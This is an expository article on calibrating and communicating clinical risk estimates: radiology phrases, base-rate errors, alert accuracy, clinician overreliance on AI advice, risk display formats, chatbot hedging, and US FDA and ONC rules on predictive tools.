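An intensive care unit could treat its staff's estimates much as it treats a model's, by recording them, comparing them with outcomes and correcting them if they are too high or too low overall. It could also use the staff's estimates and a model's together. Boeck and colleagues sorted patients by the staff's estimate and then by SAPS II, an older score of illness severity. Among patients whom the staff considered equally ill, those with low scores survived more often. When the score and the staff's estimate differ,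 the doctor has a reason to reassess the patient before telling a family that the outlook is hopeless.

### When the estimate is a word

Clinicians often express a probability in words. A doctor who reads "possible" pneumonia on an X-ray report might order a CT scan, while one who reads "likely" pneumonia might start antibiotics immediately (Zewe, *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*). Because the words influence treatment, it matters whether they match how often patients turn out to have the disease.

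In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested how well radiologists' certainty phrases were calibrated at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They took 2,662 paired reports of chest X-rays and CT scans and treated the CT reports as the truth. Because people use a word like "likely" for a range of probabilities and disagree about the range, a single percentage would be misleading, so the researchers used a survey of radiologists to give each phrase a distribution. "Consistent with" falls mostly between 90 and 100%, while "may represent" spreads widely around 50%.

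Each X-ray report then counts towards several points on the calibration curve. If "maybe" has a bell-shaped distribution around 50%, about 10% of the weight of one "maybe" might fall in the 0–20% group, 25% in 20–40%, 30% in 40–60%, 25% in 60–80% and 10% in 80–100%. The observed rate in each group is the share of the group's total weight that comes from patients whose CT scan showed the condition.

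Radiologists were generally underconfident with phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with phrases such as "likely", but the method produces some of this pattern. Suppose a radiologist wrote "maybe" for every patient and half of them had the condition. The word would be right on average, but every probability group would show an observed rate of 50%, so the curve would show underconfidence below 50% and overconfidence above it. With the distribution in the example, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.19 even though the radiologist used the phrase correctly.

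Differences between conditions are more convincing, because the spreading affects all of them. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), which is common, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to recognise on an X-ray. Individual radiologists also favoured different words, such as "may" or "likely".

The researchers then used optimal transport to find the phrase replacements that would most reduce the calibration error without greatly changing how often each phrase appears. For edema (fluid in the lungs), this meant replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may", which improved both the calibration error and the Brier score on reports held back for testing. Radiologists can follow such advice more easily than an instruction to lower every probability by 12 points, but nobody has yet tested whether they would. A report full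 of "may" could also be well calibrated and still give the doctor very little information.

The choice of patients is another limitation. Doctors often order a CT scan because an X-ray was unclear or a patient was very ill, so the phrases may be calibrated differently for people who had only the X-ray. In addition, a language model extracted the findings from the reports, and it was somewhat less accurate on the CT reports, which served as the ground truth.

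### Starting too high and moving too far

The doctor who receives a test result has to combine it with how likely the disease was beforehand, which people call the base rate. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 American primary care practitioners four written cases. Most were doctors, and about half were still in training. The table compares their median estimates with ranges that an expert panel drew from published research:

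| Disease and test | Estimate before test | Evidence | Estimate after positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

A practitioner's estimate after a test may be too high because they overestimated the probability of disease beforehand or because they gave the result too much weight. The weight of a result is its likelihood ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of disease. A positive chest X-ray should multiply the odds by about 2.6, but the practitioners' answers implied 4.8. For the exercise test, the figures were about 2.3 and 21.

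In the pneumonia case, most of the error came from the starting estimate. Someone who began at 80% and gave the X-ray its proper weight would still reach 91%, while someone who began at 33% and overweighted the X-ray would reach 70%. In the heart case, the weight given to the exercise test mattered more. Starting at 10% and weighting the test properly gives about 20%, while starting at 2.7% and using the practitioners' weight gives 37%. Training that only teaches doctors how reliable each test is would therefore improve estimates in the heart case but do little for those in the pneumonia case.

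Negative results had too little effect in some cases. The median estimate for breast cancer was 5% before a mammogram and still 5% after a negative one. For pneumonia, 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative X-ray.

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* offers a more charitable explanation, that doctors include the cost of missing a disease in the probability they report. They would then be putting caution into the estimate, where it doesn't belong, rather than misjudging the risk. This could explain some of the answers about patients, but it is unlikely to explain the answers to a purely arithmetical question in the same survey. Respondents had to give the chance that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects 1 in 1,000 people and the test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy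 people. The median answer was 95%, while the correct answer is about 2%.

The right answer is easier to see by counting people. Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 without it also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of having the disease. The practitioners seem to have given the test's 95% accuracy in healthy people as their answer, which ignores how rare the disease is. Doctors without American training also overestimate. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found overestimates in all six scenarios given to 414 doctors in Istanbul.

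### An alert that is right one time in four

Clinicians can make the same mistake with hospital alerts. Suppose a vendor truthfully says that its alert has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the patients who will deteriorate) and a specificity of 80% (it does not flag 80% of the others). On a ward where 70 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the alert flags 63 of those 70, along with 186 of the 930 who stay well. About one in four alerts is therefore correct (63 of 249).

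The same alert performs very differently in other places:

| Patients who deteriorate | Alerts per 1,000 patients | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 214 | 18 | 8% |
| 7% | 249 | 63 | 25% |
| 30% | 410 | 270 | 66% |

A nurse who moves from a high-risk unit to an ordinary ward may find that an alert she has learned to trust is now usually wrong, even though the software is the same. The absence of an alert is more reliable. On the ward where 7% of patients deteriorate, only 7 of the 751 patients without an alert do, or about 1%.

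Once a patient's risk crosses the alert threshold, staff see the same warning however high the risk is. For example, the 249 alerts might come from 200 patients with a 15% risk, of whom 30 deteriorate, and 49 patients with a risk of about 67%, of whom 33 deteriorate.

When an alert doesn't show the patient's estimated risk, staff have a harder time using what they learn at the bedside. Suppose a doctor answers an alert and notices a reassuring sign that the model doesn't use and that is three times as common in patients who stay well. If the doctor knows only that the alert is right a quarter of the time, they should lower the risk from 25% to about 10%. If the doctor could see each patient's estimate, they would lower it from 15% to 6% for one patient and from 67% to 41% for another. It might be reasonable to leave the first patient alone, but not the second.

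A yes-or-no alert can't guide both repeating a blood pressure measurement and transferring a patient to intensive care, because the two decisions need different risk thresholds. If the threshold is 30%, a patient whose estimated risk climbs from 5% to 28% overnight won't trigger the alert. A sensible design keeps the alert but lets staff see the calibrated risk behind it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

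Clinicians can use a probability well only if they notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw coloured maps that explained the predictions by showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

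Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biases were obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanatory maps highlighted bone density instead of the lungs. The explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy clinicians had lost, which could be due to chance.

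The harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit of a standard one. If these averages held elsewhere, AI without explanations would lower overall accuracy when more than about one in five predictions were biased. With explanations, the limit would be about one in three. A good model should stay well below both limits, but a model that is biased against one group of patients could exceed the limit for that group and still look helpful overall.

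*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment in which explanations added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The 0.8-point gain from adding explanations could be due to chance.

The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

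Those figures exaggerate the effect of wrong advice because the comparison is with correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Few products would be wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the researchers had also deliberately earned the readers' trust before giving wrong advice. The study is better evidence that more experienced readers defer less to advice but still defer to some extent.

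Physicians can make the same mistake as an AI system without seeing its advice, so measuring overreliance requires a comparison group that gets no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, tested a system that suggested diagnoses during consultations. The system was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where physicians could see its suggestion, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician made the same mistake. In another 120 consultations, the system ran but its suggestions were hidden. It was wrong in 47, and the physician made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%). Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

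*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) is closer to the use of probabilities in triage, because its 20 radiology residents saw AI estimates of breast cancer risk beside written cases. Residents with more advanced training were much less likely to be swayed by the estimates (odds ratio 0.09). The sample is too small to estimate the size of that effect precisely, but its direction agrees with the mammography experiment.

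*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Clinicians can't tell from a general warning which suggestions to doubt. A confidence figure for each case could help them, but only if it is lower when the system is wrong. If it is equally high for right and wrong answers, showing it will make the wrong ones more persuasive.

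### Deferring in experiments, ignoring on the ward

Studies in working hospitals give less reason to think that clinicians always follow software's advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* compares two studies of tools that advise doctors on whether to order a CT scan. In one, at five centres, doctors who ordered many scans cut their use by 6 to 10%, while those who ordered few slightly increased theirs. The other, a randomised trial in Calgary, found no significant effect. The changes in the first study may partly reflect chance, since doctors who order unusually many or few scans in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

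Staff don't always act on deterioration alerts. Even with automatic alerts, the rapid response teams at RWJBarnabas visited patients in fewer than half of high-risk stays.

Experiments and ward studies measure different situations. In an experiment, clinicians see the suggestion while they are deciding about a patient they know only on paper, and they have had little chance to learn how often such suggestions are wrong. On a ward, the alert interrupts a clinician who may already know that the patient is ill and who has seen many false alarms that week. The same doctor could reasonably ignore most alerts and still accept a wrong reading of an X-ray.

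The share of alerts that staff ignore doesn't show whether they are making mistakes. On the ward where one alert in four is true, nurses who dismissed 186 of the 249 alerts might have dismissed the 186 false ones, or all 63 true ones and 123 false ones. Likewise, a doctor who agrees with a model 90% of the time may be deferring to it or may have reached the same conclusions independently.

A hospital can check how staff use a model's risk estimates by asking a sample of them for their own estimates before and after they see the model's. Staff who use the model well will move towards its estimate more often when it turns out to be closer to the truth than their first one. If they move just as far when the model is wrong, they are deferring to it, and if they never move, they are ignoring it.

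## Ways of presenting a risk that have been tested

A hospital with a well-calibrated estimate still has to decide how to present it. The same risk can appear as 24%, "24 in 100", a drawing of 100 people, the word "possible" or a red flag. Researchers have compared such formats in hundreds of experiments, usually by asking members of the public to imagine a risk. Some experiments measured whether people remembered the number, and others measured how large it seemed, how much people trusted it or what they would choose. A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

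The fullest comparison is a review of 316 articles, published up to 2020, on communicating health probabilities to patients and other lay readers. Its results for single risks appear in two papers by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025). *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* covers memory and comprehension, and *Part 2* covers perceptions, trust and choices.

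### Percentages and counts

For a single risk, experiments don't show that counts such as "24 in 100" are clearer than percentages, despite their reputation. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on the risk of broken bones, calls counts consistently easier to understand, but Ancker and colleagues found one study in which people remembered counts slightly better and another in which they did better with percentages. They rate as strong the evidence that a risk seems equally likely and equally worrying in either form. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) cites some experiments in which risks seemed larger as counts, especially to people who were less comfortable with numbers.

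The reputation of counts probably comes from a different task. Counts help when someone has to combine a base rate with a test result, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people of whom 51 test positive. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial, supports counts for a single test but found that odds worked better for several tests in a row. With odds, the reader does one multiplication per result, while with counts they have to divide up the group again after every test. For example, if a patient's odds of disease are 1 to 4 (20%), a result that triples them gives 3 to 4 (43%), and a second result that doubles them gives 6 to 4 (60%).

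People see a risk written as "1 in 20" as bigger than the same risk written as 5% or "5 in 100", an effect that appeared in 16 of 22 findings. Bonner and colleagues, whose review advises developers of decision aids, describe the effect as small but consistent and recommend avoiding the "1 in X" format. Two risks in this format are also hard to compare, because the bigger risk has the smaller X.

In a large experiment on cancer risk, participants remembered whole percentages best, and their recall got worse with each extra decimal place, up to three. Rounding therefore makes a risk easier to remember, as well as avoiding false precision.

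A tool has to state which group and which event a probability refers to, whatever format it uses. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a patient told that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. The patient may take this to mean that 30–50% of their own sexual encounters will be affected, when it means that 30–50% of patients have the problem.

### Words and categories

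Describing a small risk in words alone usually makes it look bigger. In an experiment on the side effects of cancer treatment, *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who saw words with numbers. Format had a large effect, accounting for about 36% of the variation in estimates that other factors didn't explain, and the gap was widest for rare side effects. With words alone, people were also less accurate about risks tailored to the patient than about general ones. Adding numbers removed that difference, which matters for prediction models because all their estimates are tailored.

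European regulators define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, but readers take the word to mean a higher probability. Words also had a stronger effect than numbers on what people intended to do in 8 of the 10 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected, so people are less willing to take a drug when its side effect is described as "rare" than when it is said to affect 0.1% of patients.

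In the video trial described earlier, surrogates understood "10%" and "very unlikely" about equally well. But a doctor can't know in advance which phrases people will understand that well, and nobody can check "very unlikely" against outcomes without first deciding what probability it means.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people on a scheme that assigns a numerical range to each phrase. People came closer to the intended meaning with numbers, or with numbers and words together, than with words alone. It is unclear whether adding a word to the number helps. Bonner and colleagues cite newer studies in which the combination led people to overestimate the risk, and Ancker and colleagues found the evidence on it inconsistent. It is therefore safest to give patients the number, and to add a word only if that word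 has been tested.

Labels such as "abnormal" or "high risk" add a judgment about how good or bad the number is. Calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed people's sense of risk and their intentions more than the numbers alone did. Labels are useful when the right response is already settled, as it may be for a nurse following a protocol, but they are a poor way to inform a family whose decision depends on their own values.

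### Pictures

An icon array shows a group, often 100 small figures, with the affected ones coloured in. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found information about breast cancer screening easier with icons (rated 3.0 for difficulty) than with written counts (4.1). In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised online survey, people liked an array of 100 human figures best and read it correctly more often than any other format.

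The array must show everyone, including those who aren't affected. Compared with reading "4 in 100", people see the risk as smaller when 4 coloured figures are shown among 96 white ones, and as larger when the 4 are shown alone. Placing an array of the whole group beside the written count doesn't change how large the risk seems, according to ten findings that Ancker and colleagues rate as strong evidence. A hospital can therefore add one to help people understand the count.

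Seriously ill people may not want a picture of their risk. Lewis, Hammill and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Prognostic News to Older People with Chronic Disease*, showed six ways of giving a poor prognosis to 139 people in two Sydney hospitals, nearly all of them patients aged 70 or over. Of these, 76% found a doctor's spoken account with a written summary acceptable, and 36% found a survival graph distressing. In workshops for *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* (2026), participants often found icon arrays confusing and preferred a ring-shaped chart with the percentage in the middle. These findings are about preferences, and the format people prefer isn't necessarily the one they understand best. But a picture that upsets a third of patients should be optional.

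### Ranges and caveats

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some read a bare figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the pooled changes compared with the bare figure, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary):

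| | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If we picked at random one reader who saw the range and one who saw the bare figure, the first would trust the number less about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. If the first reader had seen the caveat instead, this would be about 65%. In a further test with 1,531 readers on the *BBC News* website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

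Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to the share of older patients who needed hospital care lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26.

These results are reassuring about trust, but people may not understand what a range tells them. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues gave British participants a forecast of 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Those who saw the range rated the forecast no more uncertain than those who saw only the single figure. Trust may have held up because the range had so little effect on how uncertain the forecast seemed. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues,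 halving or doubling the width of the range didn't significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. A family might therefore react to "24%, between 8% and 58%" much as they would to "24%, between 20% and 28%", although the first estimate is far less precise.

Keeping trust high is also the wrong goal for a weak estimate. Someone who sees a range of 8% to 58% should rely less on the 24% estimate, as van der Bles and colleagues accept in principle. A sentence saying that the range is too wide to tell a low risk from a high one might persuade them to do so. But Bonner and colleagues report that labelling uncertainty as high or low helps people grasp the general idea but can lead them to choices that don't fit their values.

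National statistics differ from a person's own chance of dying. Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons between giving a health risk as a single figure and showing its uncertainty. In five, showing the uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and the other seven showed no difference. The researchers found too few studies to draw conclusions about the effect on trust.

Best-case and worst-case scenarios express doubt differently from an interval, but families could easily confuse the two. An interval of 8% to 58% for the risk of death describes how far off the estimate may be, so 8% is not the best case for the patient, which is survival. Scenarios suit questions about time, such as how long someone with incurable cancer may live. The earlier study of cancer specialists' scenarios tested how accurate the forecasts were, not how patients understood them.

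### Do patients want to see the range?

Members of the patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own prediction, to help them decide between their options. The group for Ewing sarcoma thought that doctors should include intervals when explaining a choice of treatment. The member whose family had heard "70%" believed that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment.

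Bonner and colleagues advise caution in presenting such uncertainty, because it can be distressing and hard to understand, and nobody has settled how best to explain it. They also warn that people tend to avoid options with uncertain odds. If a family sees an interval beside the figure for continued treatment but none beside the alternative, that difference alone may push them towards the alternative.

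Neither position has strong evidence behind it. People who join a patient group probably want more information than most, and they were giving an opinion, not reacting to a number in a crisis. The advice for caution comes from a review that wasn't systematic, and the experiments on avoiding uncertain odds used imagined choices. In the Sydney survey, 71% wanted to know everything about how their illness would develop, which supports offering the range. There is also some support for asking first, since one man of 80 wanted "only enough to give me hope".

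### When a language model expresses doubt

Chatbots usually hedge in words, often in the first person. In 2024, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues tested the effect of such hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's replies began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong replies. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

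Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, studied how the explanations that come with a model's answers affect people's confidence in them. People overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

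The benefit of hedging depends on which replies are hedged. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, 80 of them right, and people follow 90% of plain replies but 70% of hedged ones. If it hedges every reply, people will follow 16 fewer right replies and only 4 fewer wrong ones than if it never hedged. If it hedges 30 replies, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, people will follow 3 fewer right replies and 3 fewer wrong ones. Judging by its confidence ratings in the aneurysm study, GPT-5.5 Thinking would be closer to the first case.

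### One patient, five displays

Imagine a 71-year-old man with pneumonia. A model estimates a 24% risk that he will die within 30 days despite full treatment, with an uncertainty interval of 8% to 58% because it learned from few patients like him. Five people need this estimate for different purposes:

| Reader | Display |
|---|---|
| Triage nurse | "RED. Doctor to see him now." The estimate is one tap away. |
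| Intensive care team | "Risk of death within 30 days with full treatment: 24% (at least 8% to 58%). About as precise as a death rate from 11 similar patients. Chest X-ray result missing." |
| Family meeting | "Of 100 people as ill as he is, our best estimate is that 24 would die within a month and 76 would live, even with full treatment. We have seen few people like him, so the number who die could be as low as 8 or as high as 58." |
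| Chatbot user (the man himself, still at home) | "Call an ambulance now." If he asks about his chances, he gets the same counts as the family. |
| Audit log | Estimate 0.243, interval 0.081 to 0.578, event, period, model version, missing data, threshold, the exact display each person saw and when, treatment decisions, outcome. |

The nurse gets an instruction because the uncertainty doesn't affect what to do. If the hospital's threshold for an immediate review is 5%, even the bottom of the interval is above it. Spencer, Absolom and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, suggest that clinicians may be more likely to use a tool that recommends an action as well as giving a prediction. But theirs is a discussion paper on cancer care, and the review by Ancker and colleagues covers only lay readers. The main reason to use the red label is therefore that the nurse has little time. A hospital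 should test the label against a display that shows the number, measuring how fast nurses act and how many patients they misjudge.

The intensive care team has time to look further, and the risk at which it would act may fall inside the interval. If the team would normally move a patient to intensive care at a risk of 30%, the interval doesn't show whether the patient has reached that risk, and getting the missing X-ray is an obvious next step. This follows from decision theory, but there is still no evidence that doctors make better decisions when they see an interval or a count of similar patients.

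The family's version has the most experimental support, although the evidence for each part comes from a different setting. It uses a count out of 100 because "about 1 in 4" would make the risk seem larger. It gives both deaths and survivors because people choose a treatment more readily when they hear how many survive than when they hear how many die. Bonner and colleagues also recommend doing the subtraction for people, since many adults struggle with numbers. The best estimate stays beside the range because, in one of the unemployment experiments, a range without it reduced trust more. The doctor should ask beforehand whether the family wants figures, have them explain the answer in their own words and leave a written summary. None of this is likely to remove surrogates' optimism, and the experiments on ranges didn't involve anyone deciding about a relative's ventilator.

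The chatbot should tell the man at home that the percentage is uncertain, but recommend an ambulance without hedging, because any risk in the interval justifies the call. "I'm not sure, but you may want to call an ambulance" could lead him to ignore good advice. That concern is an inference from the 2024 experiment, in which people answered set questions and had no symptoms of their own. The percentage is defensible only if someone has tested the model on people who contact it from home, because hospital patients tend to be sicker.

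The log doesn't have to be tested on readers, because its purpose is to let someone check the estimate later. It keeps the decimals that every other display leaves out. It also records the colour the nurse saw and the wording of the range the family heard, because an investigator can't judge either decision from "0.243" alone.

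## Rules and guidelines for stated uncertainty

An American hospital that kept the audit log described above would do so mostly by choice. The most specific advice on calibration and uncertainty comes from research guidelines that are not legally binding, and the binding rules are much vaguer.

### Guidelines for researchers

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reports of studies that build or test a prediction model. Researchers should explain how they arrived at the number of patients and name the measures they used to judge the model, such as calibration. They should also give confidence intervals for the results, including those for key subgroups. These intervals describe the model's overall performance, such as its AUC. The checklist doesn't call for an interval around each patient's risk.

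Riley and colleagues point out that most published models let people calculate only a single estimate for a patient, so a hospital that tests the model can't tell how uncertain that estimate was. They want developers to release what others need to calculate intervals, such as the full set of bootstrap models or a table of the uncertainty in the model's weights. For an ordinary regression, the table is small. A model with 11 predictors and an intercept has 12 weights, and its table would contain 78 different numbers.

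A study can report everything on the checklist and still be badly designed. Reviewers use another tool, PROBAST, to judge whether a study's methods probably made its model look better than it is. A 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, extends this to machine learning. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 models for predicting the course of COVID-19, in which 545 were at high risk of bias. They argue that reviewers should also flag any model whose estimates are very uncertain, especially if nobody has tested it well on new patients.

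The 2022 reporting guideline DECIDE-AI covers the first small trials in which staff use an AI tool on real patients. Under the guideline, researchers should report how people used the tool and what errors and harms occurred. Such a trial could reveal that nurses misread a Deterioration Index of 70 as a 70% risk, which no calibration curve would show.

A journal can require a completed checklist for publication, but a vendor that never publishes a study has no reason to fill one in.

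Methods for choosing a sample size have become stricter than the checklists. Older formulas give the minimum number of patients for a precise average risk and little overfitting. In their work on kidney injury, Riley and colleagues start instead from how wide the interval for each kind of patient should be:

1. Choose the predictors known to matter, and add traits such as ethnicity if the model has to be precise for each group.
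2. Describe how these facts combine in the intended patients, using existing, pilot or simulated records.
3. Write down a provisional formula that links the facts to the risk, for example from an earlier model.
4. Calculate how much an average patient's record reveals about the weights in that formula. Statisticians call this Fisher's unit information, I.
5. Work out each patient's interval for different numbers of patients, n.

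If x is the list of one patient's facts, the uncertainty in that patient's log odds is

variance = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients, because the width depends on the square root of the variance. By this rule, narrowing the average interval to 10 points in the earlier kidney injury example would take a total sample of very roughly 1,300 patients for the White group and 9,700 for the Asian group, if the mix of patients stayed the same. With the original 795 patients, the expected chance of putting a patient on the wrong side of the decision threshold was 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients. A developer can follow TRIPOD+AI with a sample that is far too small for some groups, because the checklist calls for an explanation of the sample size and not for a particular precision.

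### Risk scores and alerts under American device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

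The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. The agency issued this version, which it lists as final, on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The Act is binding, but the guidance contains only recommendations and the agency's current views.

Several of its examples concern predicted risks. In the cases marked "not enforced", the FDA does not intend to apply the device rules, provided the software meets the other conditions:

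| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Not enforced |
| The same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning before surgery | Not enforced |
| Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulated device |
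| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Regulated device |
| Alert for deterioration, from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Regulated device |

By this reasoning, automatic alerts from products like Epic's look like regulated devices, although the guidance doesn't name any products.

According to the National Law Review, the 2026 version removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third condition. This changes little for triage. The FDA still considers that such software fails the fourth condition, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

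Whether the FDA actively oversees a forecast depends more on urgency than on how much is at stake. A forecast of death within a year could escape active oversight even if a family uses it, over several days, to decide about life support. The agency reasons that staff then have time to examine the forecast. But in the experiment with biased predictions, explanations restored little of the accuracy that clinicians had lost, so time to examine the basis for an estimate may not be enough to catch a bad one.

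The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and validated the software. The description should cover the patients in their data and any groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. For each patient, the software should show which data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. A screen that followed this advice would show that the chest X-ray result was missing. However, the recommendations don't mention calibration or an interval around the patient's risk, so a developer could follow them and report only an AUC.

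Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a medical device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do, so OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment may affect whether regulators consider it a device, even if it tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital.

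### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

A separate American rule, HTI-1, adopted in 2023, is meant to let users of electronic record systems judge whether the algorithms in them are fair, valid and safe. It covers systems certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to the federal health department (HHS, 2023).

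Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who funded the tool, its output, its intended use, the uses it is not meant for, and the data behind it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds the tool's known risks, validation, performance and monitoring plans. The rule didn't prescribe which performance measures to use, so even a complete "model card", as people call these labels, need not contain a calibration curve.

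These duties are about to end. In December 2025, HHS proposed a rule called HTI-5 to remove them, and it took comments until 27 February 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal would have dropped 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), drops only 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it still removes the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to manage and review the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

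GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so developers still have to provide the cards in early December.

ONC's main argument for the removal is that clinicians rarely opened the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed to different readers, the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. A committee deciding whether to buy a tool has reason to read about its validation, even if a night nurse handling an emergency does not. A better test of the cards would be whether such committees rejected or changed any tools because of them. Neither side seems to have that evidence, which is unsurprising for a requirement less than two years old.

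ONC also cites the cost to developers. The expected savings of $1.55 billion come from the whole rule, so they don't show what the cards cost.

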